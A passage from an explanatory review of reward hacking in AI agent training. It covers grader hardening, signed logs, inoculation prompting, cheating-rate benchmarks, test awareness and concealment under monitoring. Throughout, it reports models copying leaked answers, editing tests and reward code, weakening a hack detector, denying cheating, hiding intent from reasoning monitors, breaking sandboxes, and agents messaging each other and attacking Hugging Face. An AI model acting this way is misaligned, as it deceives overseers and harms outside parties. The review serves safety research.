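| Meaning | Passing the checks means doing the intended task | None |

The 82–95% range covers the first four dimensions together. No other measure was nearly as effective. Hiding the grader's files until scoring began had most of the same effect on observation, which suggests that most leaks came from files left in the agent's environment. Read-only files secured a third of the packages exposed on authority. Running the agent under a low-privilege account secured about half of those exposed on observation or authority.

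Blocking the network secured only 2%, because most of these exploits were local. But all five of Xiaomi's example cheats in repair tasks used the network, for instance to install a newer release of the project or read the discussion of the original bug. A network block therefore helps more when the answer is online, as it usually is for tasks built from public code.

Some packages remained exposed even on the first four dimensions. In some cases the leak came through a service the agent had to use for the task, such as a mailbox. In others, the agent hid something inside the one file it was supposed to submit. In a theorem-proving task, an agent submitted source code that switched off part of the proof checker. The separate grader rebuilt the project as instructed, with the check disabled, and awarded full marks.

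These figures are estimates of which past exploits each measure would have stopped. Zheng and colleagues did not rerun the agents with the measures in place, and an agent blocked from using one exploit may look for another.

### Running the same agents in a hardened environment

Thaman (2026) ran agents under both conditions in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*. The benchmark has 13 models process data, search logs, speed up programs and reconstruct damaged files. In the original version, the grading scripts and some background data are stored next to the agent's files. Thaman intended this to match common practice in public benchmarks.

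The hardened version limits which files the agent can read, protects the grading files, rejects badly formed answers, verifies each step of the work, and randomizes intermediate results. Exploits fell from 6.5% of runs to 0.8%. Task success went from 83.2% to 82.8%, which could be due to chance.

In one task, for example, the agent had to search a large log for certain records. OpenAI's o3 found a file of precomputed answers, which the task description didn't mention, and copied the answers. When Thaman removed the agent's access to that file, o3 searched the log instead. This supports the view that an agent will often do a task as intended if the shortcut is removed.

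Protecting the grading files and checking formats more strictly reduced exploits by 41.5%, and limiting file access reduced them by 36.9%. All the measures combined reduced them by 87.7%. Fixed rules identified the exploits, so the true exploit rates may be higher if agents used tricks the rules didn't cover.

Thaman also made the tasks harder without adding any loopholes, and every model cheated more. The rate for o3 rose from 11.8% to 19.6%, and Claude Opus 4.5, which never cheated on the standard tasks, cheated in 1.2% of runs on the harder ones. An environment that looks safe on easy tasks may therefore need more protection on hard ones, where models have the most to learn.

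### Evidence that the agent cannot write

Final files don't show how an agent produced them. An agent can open a file that its instructions forbid it to open, finish the job and leave no trace in the result. Its transcript may not help either, because the agent writes part of it. Zheng and colleagues found that a detector using only transcripts and outcomes was 36% accurate at identifying whether an agent had exploited a weakness. Their system, which also used records from the surrounding infrastructure, was 96% accurate in the cases where it reached a verdict.

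In *Signed RL Environments*, Ghosh (2026) computes the reward entirely from records of this kind. The agent can act only through channels that the developer controls. A separate program, which the agent can't reach, records each command, each attempt to reach the network and each opening of a forbidden file, and adds a cryptographic signature that reveals later changes. After the agent attempts the task, a grader without network access checks the signatures and computes the reward from the signed record, which includes the final state of the task. Anyone with the record can repeat the calculation.

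In one of Ghosh's tasks, the agent has to replace a leaked password-like key used by several services without opening a file that holds other services' secrets. Three current Claude models opened that file in 11 of 24 attempts, usually while searching the whole project for remaining copies of the old key. Some filtered the file out of the search results, but the search had already opened it. A grader that checked only the final state would have missed these violations.

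Ghosh then added a paragraph to the instructions that repeated the rule and explained that a search counts as opening the file. Violations fell to 0 of 24. The clearer instructions caused this drop, and the signed record only made it measurable. For the smallest model, Claude Haiku, violations fell from 7 of 8 to 0 of 8. With only eight attempts per model in each condition, the results for the other two models were not significant on their own.

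Ghosh first puts each task's grader through a *release gate*, which runs honest solutions and scripted cheats and releases the task only if every honest solution gets full marks and every cheat scores 0. The three released tasks have 4 distinct honest solutions and 40 cheats between them, including false reports, faked test results and disguised leaks of secrets. Most cheats do the whole job honestly except for one violation, so a score of 0 shows that the grader caught it.

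Trial runs and hostile reviews still exposed holes that the first set of cheats had not. For example, a fake copy of the testing program could print a passing result, and submitted code could search for the hidden tests while the grader ran it. Ghosh fixed these holes and added checks for them. The grader now runs submitted code under a restricted account that cannot read the hidden tests. Ghosh also corrected errors that had given some honest work a score of 0.

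Claude Opus 5.5 then completed 127 attempts on eight tasks without taking a shortcut that a grader would have rewarded. That is encouraging, but only one of the eight tasks is public, and Ghosh warns that a model trained against the graders might find loopholes in them that ordinary use does not reveal.

### Weaker models that prepare graders for stronger ones

People can't write 40 cheats by hand for each of thousands of training tasks. Zeng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments*, automated finding and fixing holes in graders. They also asked whether a weaker model could secure a grader against stronger agents, since developers will want to secure environments before they train their next model.

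Their method first moves the grader to a separate environment. It then repeats the following loop up to 15 times:

1. A model acting as the attacker tries to get full marks without doing the task. It can read the grader's code, which compensates for its being weaker than the agents the grader will later face.
2. If it succeeds, a model acting as the fixer changes the grader, the agent's environment, or the list of files that the grader accepts.
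3. Another model reviews the change, known honest solutions must still pass, and a fresh agent must be able to solve the task without hints.
4. If the change passes all three checks, the next attack targets the repaired version.

Zeng and colleagues used two smaller OpenAI models, GPT-5.6-Luna and GPT-5.6-Terra, for the loop. They then asked three stronger models to cheat, with three attempts at each task. The tasks came from Terminal Bench and SETA, which test command-line work, and KernelBench, which tests writing faster programs for graphics processors.

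| Tasks | Attacker | Attack success, original | After separation | After hardening | After hardening, with grader's code visible | Honest success, original → hardened |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal Bench | GPT-5.6-Sol | 43.5% | 19.9% | 7.8% | 49.3% | 90.5% → 92.5% |
| Terminal Bench | Claude Opus 5 | 69.9% | 30.1% | 12.1% | 63.1% | 93.1% → 91.2% |
| Terminal Bench | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23.2% | 19.9% | 8.2% | 40.2% | 80.7% → 79.1% |
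| SETA | GPT-5.6-Sol | 69.0% | 46.9% | 20.2% | 66.2% | 94.2% → 90.3% |
| SETA | Claude Opus 5 | 90.1% | 62.8% | 35.1% | 74.2% | 95.3% → 90.3% |
| SETA | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 71.2% | 63.2% | 27.5% | 71.8% | 92.5% → 84.5% |
| KernelBench | GPT-5.6-Sol | 85.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 62.9% | 95.6% → 96.9% |
| KernelBench | Claude Opus 5 | 93.1% | 3.1% | 0.0% | 81.1% | 98.7% → 98.1% |
| KernelBench | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 50.9% | 1.3% | 1.9% | 44.0% | 92.5% → 90.6% |

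Separation alone nearly eliminated successful attacks on KernelBench, but adding the loop reduced them much further on the other two collections. When the attacker had no access to the grader's code, the final success rate of Claude Opus 5 on Terminal Bench was 25.8%, compared with 12.1% when the attacker had access.

Another Astropy repair task shows that repeated rounds help because each fix exposes the next weakness. After separation, the grader still accepted the agent's whole working directory, including replacement tests. The fixer limited the transfer to one source file and added its own tests. The attacker then interfered with the tools those tests used to compare results, and later tried inventing answers for known cases and ending the tests early. Claude Opus 5, shown the final grader's code, failed to exploit it in all three attempts, but succeeded in all three against a version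 that the fixer had repaired only once, using attacks collected in advance.

Honest success changed little on Terminal Bench and KernelBench but fell by 4 to 8 percentage points on SETA. The checks on each repair limited these losses. When Zeng and colleagues removed them, honest success for Claude Opus 5 on Terminal Bench fell to 71.2%, because the fixer blocked legitimate solutions along with cheats. In one task, the fresh agent's failure revealed that a repair had left out a file needed by a valid new solution, even though all 11 known solutions passed.

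These figures leave out tasks that could not be converted. Of 241 SETA tasks, 155 still worked after separation and could be solved in a preliminary check. A developer applying the method to a whole collection would have to repair or discard the rest.

Many graders also remained vulnerable. Before hardening, Claude Opus 5 could cheat on 295 tasks across the three collections, and afterward it still succeeded at least once on 94 of them. When it could read the grader's code, it succeeded in most attempts. Three failed attacks are weak evidence about training, where a model may attempt similar tasks thousands of times and one success is enough for the update to reinforce the cheat. Zeng and colleagues leave tests during reinforcement learning to future work.

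### What developers do in production

Xiaomi used a similar method when it trained MiMo-V2.6. After cleaning the environments, it had a dedicated agent search them for ways to cheat, starting from cheats seen in earlier experiments. The agent found many cheats that Xiaomi had not observed in training. Xiaomi blocked them and repeated the search until the agent could no longer find a successful exploit in any environment.

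Xiaomi continued to check for cheating during training. A grading model compared attempts at the same coding task, and if it found evidence that an attempt relied on a leaked or external answer, it set that attempt's reward to zero. Confirmed cheats stayed below 2% of attempts throughout training for both versions of the model. This is a useful result from a large production run, but the figure excludes cheats that the grading model missed, and the company didn't report a comparable run without the protections.

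IQuest Research prepares environments in much the same way and adapts them to each kind of task. For instance, an agent asked to recreate a program from its compiled form gets a new container with only the compiled program and its documentation. The grader must pass reference solutions and fail solutions that do nothing. Rules and language models then check the agent's attempts for cheating, and the developers exclude confirmed cases from training. IQuest Research gives no figures for how much cheating these measures prevented.

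Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) shows how hard it is to keep graders and environments secure as the number of environments grows. By spring 2026, the company was producing environments faster than it could check them. In April it stopped all changes to its production environments for about a month and rebuilt the system. It flagged more than 10% of the environments in use, for problems ranging from reward hacking to broken tasks, and returned them to use only after they were fixed. Even so, some flawed environments went undetected, and human reviewers wrongly dismissed some of the automatic warnings.

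Anthropic also tested what happens without such protections by training a model on 80 environments known to be hackable. In simulations, the model broke out of its test environment and attacked other systems, and it was willing to tamper with its own reward function. It did not behave as badly before this training. This suggests that training in insecure environments can change a model's behavior well beyond the tasks in those environments. But because Anthropic chose only hackable environments, the experiment doesn't show how much damage a few flawed ones would do among thousands of sound ones.

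### Work that passes the tests but misses the intent

Isolation protects a grader from interference but doesn't help if the grader checks the wrong thing. BenchShield found that no isolation measure secured any package against this second problem. In one task, an agent had to identify which records in a telecom company's data belonged to the same customer. The agent found the hidden answers in a public repository, copied them into the required format, and passed every test. The file was correct and submitted by the permitted route, so the file itself showed no sign of cheating.

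Better records can reveal some of these cases. If the rules forbid downloading the answers, a record of the agent's network use can show that it did so. Records don't help when the agent follows every explicit rule and exploits a weak test. In one of Zeng and colleagues' examples, a program was supposed to judge the health of hard disks from diagnostic data. It instead guessed from the file names, which happened to include words like "healthy" and "failing".

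This seriously limits isolation, but current-reward-function optimization has the same limit, as the earlier lookup table example showed. MONA would help only if the overseer recognized the shortcut, and a developer who can recognize it can usually also write a better test.

Securing a grader must include improving what it checks. Xiaomi has a coding agent attempt each task four times, then has a second agent compare the solutions with the task description and the test results. The tests may be too weak if a wrong solution passes, or may require something the description never mentioned if a correct one fails. Xiaomi revises or removes such unstated requirements, because a grader that rejects correct solutions also gives a false training signal.

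Tests can still pass poor work. Xiaomi found that models trained on test results alone increasingly hid errors, loosened checks and changed settings to suit the evaluation. Models trained with a grading model, which also ranks passing solutions by quality, tended to make smaller and more precise changes. But the grading model is then part of the reward, so an agent might learn to exploit its judgments too.

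Another option is to correct for the grader's mistakes during training. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* proposes checking whether a sample of the model's answers are actually correct and using the results to adjust the training update. In contextual bandits, which are one-step decision problems, this reduced reward hacking and increased the share of correct answers. The method still requires someone who can tell whether the sampled answers are correct, and on some tasks people can't easily do that.

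## The case for training models not to cheat

Zeng and colleagues found that even carefully hardened graders have exploitable flaws, so a developer that trains a model in thousands of environments should expect some of them to reward cheating. After training, customers will use the model on their own code and accounts, which the developer can't secure and which often have no grader. A model that declines to cheat when it has the chance would behave well in both training and deployment.

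Such a model is also less likely to learn to cheat from a flawed environment, because training can reinforce a cheat only after the model has tried it. Suppose a training run includes 100,000 attempts at tasks whose tests the model can edit. If the model edits the tests once in a thousand attempts, it will do so about 100 times, and GRPO will reinforce the edits that succeed. If it edits them once in ten million attempts, it will probably never do so during the run, so the flaw will cause no harm.

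### What else a model learns when it learns to cheat

An early experiment at Anthropic tested whether small cheats lead to larger ones. In *Sycophancy to Subterfuge*, Denison, MacDiarmid and colleagues (2024) trained a language model on a series of tasks that it could game in increasingly serious ways. It began by flattering users' political views and went on to alter a checklist so that unfinished work looked complete. The researchers then gave it access to code that supposedly computed the model's reward, which it had not seen in training. In 45 of 32,768 trials it rewrote the code to raise its reward, and in 7 of those it also changed the tests to hide this. A model trained only to be helpful never tampered with its reward code in 100,000 trials. Retraining the first model not to game the earlier tasks made tampering rarer but didn't eliminate it.

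The tampering rate was only about 0.14%, and the researchers had built the tasks to encourage it. The experiment showed that a model could go from gaming to tampering without being specifically trained to tamper, but it didn't show that ordinary training would lead to tampering.

MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues (2025) used a setup closer to ordinary training in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. They taught a pretrained model several ways to cheat, through invented documents or hints in the prompt, then trained it with reinforcement learning on real Anthropic coding environments known to be hackable. One cheat made the program exit with a success signal before any test could fail.

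The model learned to cheat, as the researchers expected. At about the same point in training, it also began to behave worse in situations unrelated to coding tests, though nobody had trained it to. It reasoned about harmful goals, cooperated with malicious people and pretended to share its developers' aims. When the researchers asked it to work on code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to weaken the detector in 12% of attempts. Researchers call this effect *emergent misalignment*, in which training on one narrow kind of bad behavior makes a model behave badly much more widely.

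Ordinary safety training on chat-style prompts made the model behave well in chat-style tests, but it still misbehaved when it worked as an agent. Three remedies were effective: preventing the model from cheating, extending its safety training to more kinds of situations, and telling it during training that cheating was acceptable. The last remedy, called *inoculation prompting*, reduced misalignment by 75–90%, although the model still cheated in more than 99% of attempts.

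In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) reproduced the main result on an open model, Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. They used 103 coding problems from ImpossibleBench, each of which contains a wrong test, so no correct solution can pass. The prompt hinted at two cheats. They then measured misalignment in a range of simulated situations. In one, the model could use blackmail to stop its company from installing a monitoring system. In another, it could frame a human colleague for breaking financial rules, which would lead the company to expand an AI trading program.

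Misalignment rose as the model learned to cheat. It didn't rise in runs where the model never learned to cheat, and it stayed low when the researchers closed the loopholes. This supports both kinds of training-signal hygiene, since a secure environment prevents the cheating that leads to wider misalignment. Because every problem in the experiment rewarded cheating, the results don't show how many flawed environments a large training run can contain before misalignment rises.

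Training a model on minor cheating can also lead it to cheat in more harmful ways. In *supervised finetuning on low harm reward hacking generalises*, researchers trained a model on examples of low-harm cheating from a set of 8,993 generated tasks. The model then cheated successfully much more often on tasks where cheating would do serious harm.

### Rewarding honest work and honest failure

The simplest way to train a better disposition is to show the model examples of honest behavior, such as an agent that finds a broken test and reports it. This can work very well in situations close to the examples. After o3's safety training, for instance, misaligned actions almost disappeared from a test that tempts the model to falsify a log. It is less reliable in situations that differ more from the examples, as MacDiarmid and colleagues found when they trained only on chats. Jose and Stastny also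 cite Korbak and colleagues (2026), who found that the effects of teaching alignment before the final stages of training often did not survive those stages.

A developer can grade how the agent did the task as well as the result. OpenAI expanded its use of such graders after its agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026. According to the company's technical report, cheating had increased over the training runs that contributed to the break-in. In one case, an agent found a way to reach the program it was supposed to recreate, copied it exactly and received a reward. OpenAI had fixed most such loopholes but missed some.

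The new graders reward a model for recognizing a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping safely. OpenAI is also building environments that teach models to distrust unauthorized instructions from other agents and to stay within their permissions when they find exposed passwords or new tools. It will run alignment graders throughout reinforcement learning and set thresholds for intervening in a training run when behavior gets worse. These measures are still planned or in progress, so they are better evidence of what OpenAI thinks went wrong than of what works.

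The reward for stopping is hard to set because it must be high enough to make cheating the worse option but low enough that the model still attempts difficult tasks. Suppose solving a task earns 1 point, failing earns 0, and stopping earns $s$. A model that expects to solve the task with probability $p$ scores higher on average by stopping whenever $s > p$. If $s$ is 0.3, it will give up on tasks it could solve a quarter of the time, which are among the most useful for training. If the grader catches a cheat with probability $c$ and gives it 0, cheating earns $1-c$ on average. With $s$ at 0.3, stopping beats cheating only if the grader catches more than 70% of cheats.

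The developer can avoid this trade-off by giving full reward for stopping only when the task is broken. That requires knowing which tasks are broken, so the developer has to break some deliberately, as ImpossibleBench does. The model may then learn to recognize the kinds of damage the developer thought of, and do worse on tasks that are broken in other ways or are just very hard.

Wu and Tang (2026) show in *From Rebound to Remedy* why honest solutions also need to earn reward. They trained two small models, Phi-4-mini and Llama 3.2 3B, on programming problems and let them rewrite the function that ran the tests. Both models immediately tried this but failed, because their own solutions couldn't pass the new tests they wrote. They then went back to solving the problems. On medium and hard problems, honest solutions earned little reward, and after about 25 training steps the models returned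 to rewriting the tests. This time they replaced each check with a line that only printed a message.

With easier problems, Phi-4-mini did not go back to cheating, but the weaker Llama model did. When the researchers limited how many correct solutions could count toward each update, both models returned to cheating sooner. A model that stops cheating early in training may therefore start again when the tasks become harder.

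Their remedy is a penalty based on the model's internal activity. The researchers compared the model's internal states on 60 pairs of everyday sentences that differed in whether they described taking a shortcut. The average difference gives a direction in the model's internal state, and each attempt gets a score for how far it lies along that direction. If $z_i$ is how far an attempt's score is above the average for attempts at the same problem, in standard deviations, the reward becomes

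$$r_i' = r_i - \alpha\,\max(z_i, 0)$$

With $\alpha = 2$, a cheat that would have earned the full 3.5 points earns only 0.5 if its score is 1.5 standard deviations above average. The score separated cheating from other attempts very well, although none of the sentences were about code. Penalizing high scores during training suppressed cheating more robustly than removing the signal while the model wrote its answers.

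A model might still learn to cheat without activating the signal. Wu and Tang found that the direction hardly changed during reinforcement learning, but they checked this in models trained without the penalty, so training gave those models no incentive to hide anything. They also note that keeping an agent from editing its tests is generally simpler than monitoring its internal states.

### Telling the model that the cheat is allowed

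With inoculation prompting, developers accept that the model will cheat in some training environments and try to limit what it learns from doing so. They add a line to the training prompt that asks for or permits the cheat, then leave the line out after training. One of Jose and Stastny's prompts includes the line "Reward hacking is considered aligned behavior in this case."

Without such a line, training rewards the model for something it has learned from human writing to regard as dishonest, and the update may then strengthen dishonest behavior in general. With the line, the same action follows instructions, so the update is less likely to change how the model behaves elsewhere. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) describes the effect as moving the triggers for the harmful behavior out of the situations the model normally works in.

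Jose and Stastny found that inoculated models cheated during training but ended up about as well aligned as models that had never learned to cheat. *Countdown-Code* (2026) tested the method on two Qwen models that solved arithmetic puzzles and could tamper with the code that checked their answers. Both models cheated in nearly 100% of training attempts, but they almost never cheated after the researchers removed the extra line.

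Golechha and colleagues (2026) tried to replicate MacDiarmid and colleagues' work and found no measurable benefit from inoculation on the models they tested. Jose and Stastny did find a benefit using some of the same misalignment tests, so the difference may come from the models or the training environments, but nobody seems to have established which.

Inoculation also ties the cheating to a prompt, and a similar prompt may bring it back. To prevent this, *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026) uses a specially trained label that ordinary text can't reproduce. After this training, two of three models hard-coded test answers far less often than after standard inoculation. But typed descriptions of hard-coding still led Qwen and Gemma to hard-code answers again, and the method failed on two other tasks. In one, models agreed with wrong answers more often than after standard inoculation.

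Jose and Stastny wanted to inoculate a model before it went through training that its developer didn't control. They trained it on about 56,000 invented documents that presented reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find flaws. The model adopted this view. It described reward hacking favorably, defended its opinion in debates and approved of its own cheating.

Reinforcement learning then made the model that had read the documents more misaligned than models that hadn't. Its misalignment scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 across runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for the others. It was also quicker to learn to cheat, partly because the documents described the cheats. Jose and Stastny suggest that the documents, which were meant to break the association between reward hacking and misalignment, strengthened it instead. A developer who had only asked the model about its beliefs would have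 expected the opposite result.

Even when inoculation works, it mainly limits the damage from cheating. The model doesn't learn to solve the task from attempts where it cheated, and the added line can make it start cheating sooner. A developer who knows an environment is flawed would usually do better to fix it. Inoculation is most useful for flaws that the developer suspects but hasn't found.

### How often current models cheat

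*Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* tests whether agents cheat when cheating is easy. Each of its 89 command-line tasks has an added folder containing the official solution and tests, and software records whether the agent opens them. The researchers ran five agents on each task, both without a warning and with each of four increasingly specific warnings. The method comes from *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026), which used text-based games.

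| Agent | No warning | "Avoid any hacking vulnerability" | "Avoid any information leak" | "Don't open solutions or tests" | "Don't read this folder" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 34.5% | 15.9% | 5.7% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.7% | 17.4% | 2.3% | 1.1% | 0% |
| Kimi K3 | 22.7% | 11.8% | 2.3% | 0% | 0% |
| GLM-5.2 | 44.9% | 25.0% | 5.7% | 3.4% | 4.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 47.7% | 59.8% | 52.3% | 7.0% | 16.3% |

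The column headings paraphrase the warnings. The second column is the most realistic, because a developer who knew about a specific leak would remove it. In that condition, four of the agents cheated on 12–25% of tasks and Gemini on 60%. These rates are lower bounds, since the software detects only the planted cheats. Agents cheated more on harder tasks, but cheating wasn't simply a last resort, since half of the first cheats came in the first quarter of a run.

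The figures in the first column are harder to interpret because the note in the folder describes the files as being for checking tasks and scoring submissions but doesn't forbid reading them. In one run without a warning, Claude Opus 5 read the tests, told the user that it had matched its solution to them and offered to start again without them. That is much less worrying than a run in which it had been warned about a leak and still consulted the official solution, on the grounds that it needed only the method. After being told not to read the folder, GLM-5.2 considered whether it could run the files instead.

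How often an agent cheats varies widely between benchmarks. In the same study, four of these agents cheated on 78–100% of the impossible tasks in ImpossibleBench, but on at most 2% of tasks in EvilGenie. Of the four, GLM-5.2 cheated most often on the planted files and least often on the impossible tasks. A model may therefore have several cheating habits that developers have to train against separately, and a low cheating rate on one benchmark is weak evidence of a low rate on others.

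The latest models generally do better. The AI safety company Gray Swan launched its Frontier Hazard Tracker in December 2026 with a test of 25 scenarios in 11 environments. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the seven models with the lowest cheating rates all came from OpenAI and Anthropic. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of cases, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) adds that Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 each cheated in 4.1% of cases, and Grok 4.7 in 50.9%.

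Such large differences between capable models suggest that cheating depends heavily on how developers train them, but don't show which part of the training helped. OpenAI and Anthropic may have secured their environments better, trained better dispositions, or trained on situations similar to the tests. Gray Swan's definition of cheating is also broad. It covers a scenario in which an agent that had to free up storage deleted a large file that another team was using, which is reckless but doesn't deceive a grader.

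Anthropic reported a sharp drop in sandbox-breaking between two recent models. In a deliberately weakened sandbox, Claude Mythos 5 used passwords or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, compared with 3.1% for Claude Mythos 5.2 and 3.3% for Opus 5.5 (Help Net Security, *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, 2026). Mythos 5 also went beyond the permitted scope in 9 of 43 runs of a separate test by the UK AI Security Institute and affected real people and organizations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Earlier that year, the institute tested five leading models for cheating on cybersecurity tasks. All five cheated, and most denied it when asked (Constantin, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, 2026).

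### When a model suspects a test

A model that behaves better when it suspects a test will look safer than it is. If it suspects a test in a share $q$ of test runs, cheats at rate $a$ in those runs and at rate $b$ in the rest, the measured rate is

$$m = q\,a + (1-q)\,b$$

Suppose a model cheats 30% of the time when it thinks the work is real, but never when it suspects a test. If it suspects 90% of tests, its measured cheating rate will be 3%, a tenth of what users would see if the model took their work to be real.

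There is some evidence that the newest models cheat less when told they are being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) told models at the start of a task that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behavior. Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while that of its predecessor, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57% to 53%. The test used only one environment, and peralice calls the work very tentative.

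On peralice's full benchmark, Fable 5.2 cheated about 10% of the time and Opus 5.5 about 30%. In some of these cases, Fable described its solutions falsely, giving numbers that differed from those in its code, which at first looked like mistakes by the grader. Fable also exploited flaws in a task from another benchmark that had not been designed as a trap. The improvement may therefore be largest on tasks that look like tests of honesty.

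Anthropic found that internal readings linked the model's belief that it was being tested to a specific choice in 43% of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2 and 36% for Opus 5.5, according to cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*. But cheema notes that Anthropic published little about whether this belief made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. The 43% also comes from different tests than the 3.1%, so it can't be used to correct that figure.

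Developers could measure the effect by suppressing the model's internal signs of suspicion, or by comparing its behavior in tests with its behavior on similar work in real use. Without such a comparison, the fall from 39% to 3.1% is good evidence that Mythos 5.2 behaves better in tests, but weaker evidence about how it behaves elsewhere.

### Penalties that teach concealment

Training against cheating can also teach a model to hide it. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Google, October 2026) describes an accidental example, in which a training run penalized shortcuts that appeared in the model's written reasoning. Shortcuts the model discussed openly fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. A developer who monitored only the reasoning would have seen a large improvement. Google cites the result as a reason not to penalize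 a model's written reasoning.

Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI had found the same problem in a deliberate experiment, described in *Monitoring reasoning models for misbehavior*. They had a second model read an agent's reasoning and penalized the agent when the monitor detected cheating. With enough training, the agent kept cheating but stopped writing down its intention to do so. Leaving the reasoning unpenalized may not prevent concealment either. Mitrani Hadida and colleagues (2026) found that a model penalized only for its final actions can still learn to conceal its reasoning, and that it then does so on unfamiliar tasks.

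These results don't rule out penalties for cheating. A model can't easily avoid a penalty based on reliable evidence, such as Ghosh's signed records, without giving up the kinds of cheating those records reveal. Penalties are riskiest when the developer uses the same evidence to train the model and to check whether the training worked, as Uesato and colleagues showed with their tampering detector.

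### Cheats that spread between agents

A model that doesn't cheat when working alone may cheat when it can see other agents' work. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, tested this in 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents. The agents worked on problems from ImpossibleBench, and their instructions forbade tailoring code to the tests. An agent that couldn't complete a task as specified could stop and explain why.

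Most of the experiments used one OpenAI model, GPT-5.6-luna. Working alone, it cheated in 7% of cases. In teams, each agent could read a file of its teammates' earlier submissions, labeled as accepted or rejected. After seeing an accepted cheat, 94% of agents cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. The model's parameters were the same in both conditions, so training did not cause the difference.

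Agents may copy the cheat because it shows them how to pass a test that every correct solution fails. They may also take the label to mean that cheating is allowed. The first explanation must matter, because most agents copied even a cheat labeled as rejected. Adding a line that an audit had reversed the acceptance reduced copying only from 96% to 68%.

Agents also cheat more when their instructions seem to permit it. In the first round, when the team's file was still empty, a third of agents cheated. Vaid traced this to a sentence in the instructions saying that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. Of 68 agents working alone with that sentence, 30 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 in teams with an empty file and no such sentence.

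This finding raises a concern about inoculation prompting, which depends on the model learning to cheat only with permission. A model trained that way might treat an automatic "accepted" label as permission. Vaid didn't test inoculated models, but developers could easily check whether this happens.

Catching cheats only partly prevented more cheating. In one experiment, an AI reviewer approved 1 of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that then saw a reviewed cheat also cheated. Warnings helped most when they came early. After an honest agent warned the team about the faulty test, 20% of agents copied an unlabeled cheat, but 82% copied one that the system had already accepted.

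Cheating also sometimes carried over to new problems. Some agents solved two problems in one conversation, the second with an empty file. Of those who had seen an accepted cheat during the first problem, 70% cheated on the second, compared with 32% of the others. When a new agent took over with only written notes, the difference nearly disappeared. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbor cheated, compared with 2% of the others. On a second problem, though, all 3,055 agents in the networks followed the rule.

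The headline figure of 94% doesn't apply to every model. Seeing one accepted cheat raised the cheating rate from 17% to 58% for GPT-5.6-terra and from 9% to 86% for the much older GPT-4.1. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases, even when it could see an accepted cheat. A current model therefore seems able to resist copying teammates' cheats. However, Vaid tested only one Anthropic model and cites a study in which an earlier one, Claude Opus 4.7, copied teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5.

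For systems in use now, Vaid recommends labeling work as accepted only after it passes hidden tests. That would keep most cheats of this kind from getting the label, but agents would still see the rejected cheats unless the system also removed them from the shared file. The experiments didn't test removing them.

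## Do the protections hold as agents become more capable?

Researchers have tested these protections only on the agents available at the time, and developers keep training more capable ones. Everitt and colleagues expected isolation to fail eventually, because an agent that gains from tampering has reason to keep looking for ways to do it. Developers who rely on isolation reply that defenders improve too. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) predicts that models will soon do most security work, including defending against other models, and that safeguards will therefore improve as models become more capable. Zeng and colleagues support this by showing that weaker models can help harden graders, although many of their graders remained exploitable.

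Defenses could improve as fast as agents do and still fail, because training gives agents so many chances to find a flaw.

### How training searches for flaws

Suppose an agent has a one-in-a-million chance of accidentally exploiting a flaw in its grader in each episode, or attempt at a task. A developer who runs 10,000 test episodes has about a 1% chance of seeing this happen. Over ten million training episodes, the agent would exploit the flaw ten times on average, with about a 1 in 22,000 chance of never doing so.

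The average of ten holds only if the agent doesn't learn from its successes, but training reinforces each one. If every success doubled the rate of cheating, the first would take a million episodes on average, the second another half a million, and the third a quarter of a million. The agent would reach ten successes in about two million episodes, and by then it would be cheating in about one episode in a thousand.

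Real training updates may be much weaker. *Fixed or just hidden?* (Hochberg, 2026) models training as natural selection. In its simulations, concealed cheating that began very rare did not always spread before the run ended. A developer can also search for flaws more efficiently than by chance if an attacker reads the grader's code, but the developer has to find a flaw before the agent learns to exploit it in training.

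Adding independent barriers greatly reduces the number of breaches. If an agent has to get past three barriers, and each fails once in a hundred attempts, all three fail together once in a million. Over ten million attempts, that allows ten breaches on average, and a fourth barrier would reduce the average to 0.1. But if a more capable agent could defeat each barrier once in ten attempts, three barriers would allow 10,000 breaches over the same number of attempts. The calculation doesn't hold if one flaw opens several barriers at once, as happened at OpenAI.

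### The July 2026 incident

In July 2026, OpenAI tested several models on ExploitGym, a cybersecurity benchmark. Each task gives an agent software with a known weakness, which the agent must exploit to retrieve a hidden string called a flag. OpenAI turned off some of its usual safeguards to measure the models' full ability. It launched tens of thousands of agents and intended them to work separately, without internet access, but they could all install software from a shared internal service.

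*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reconstructs what happened next. Many agents had received tasks that were unintentionally impossible to solve in the required way. While looking for alternatives, some found they could leave each other messages on the shared service. About 1,200 agents exchanged over 70,000 messages and files this way. Agents also found a way onto the internet, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. They ran code on its servers and obtained some private data.

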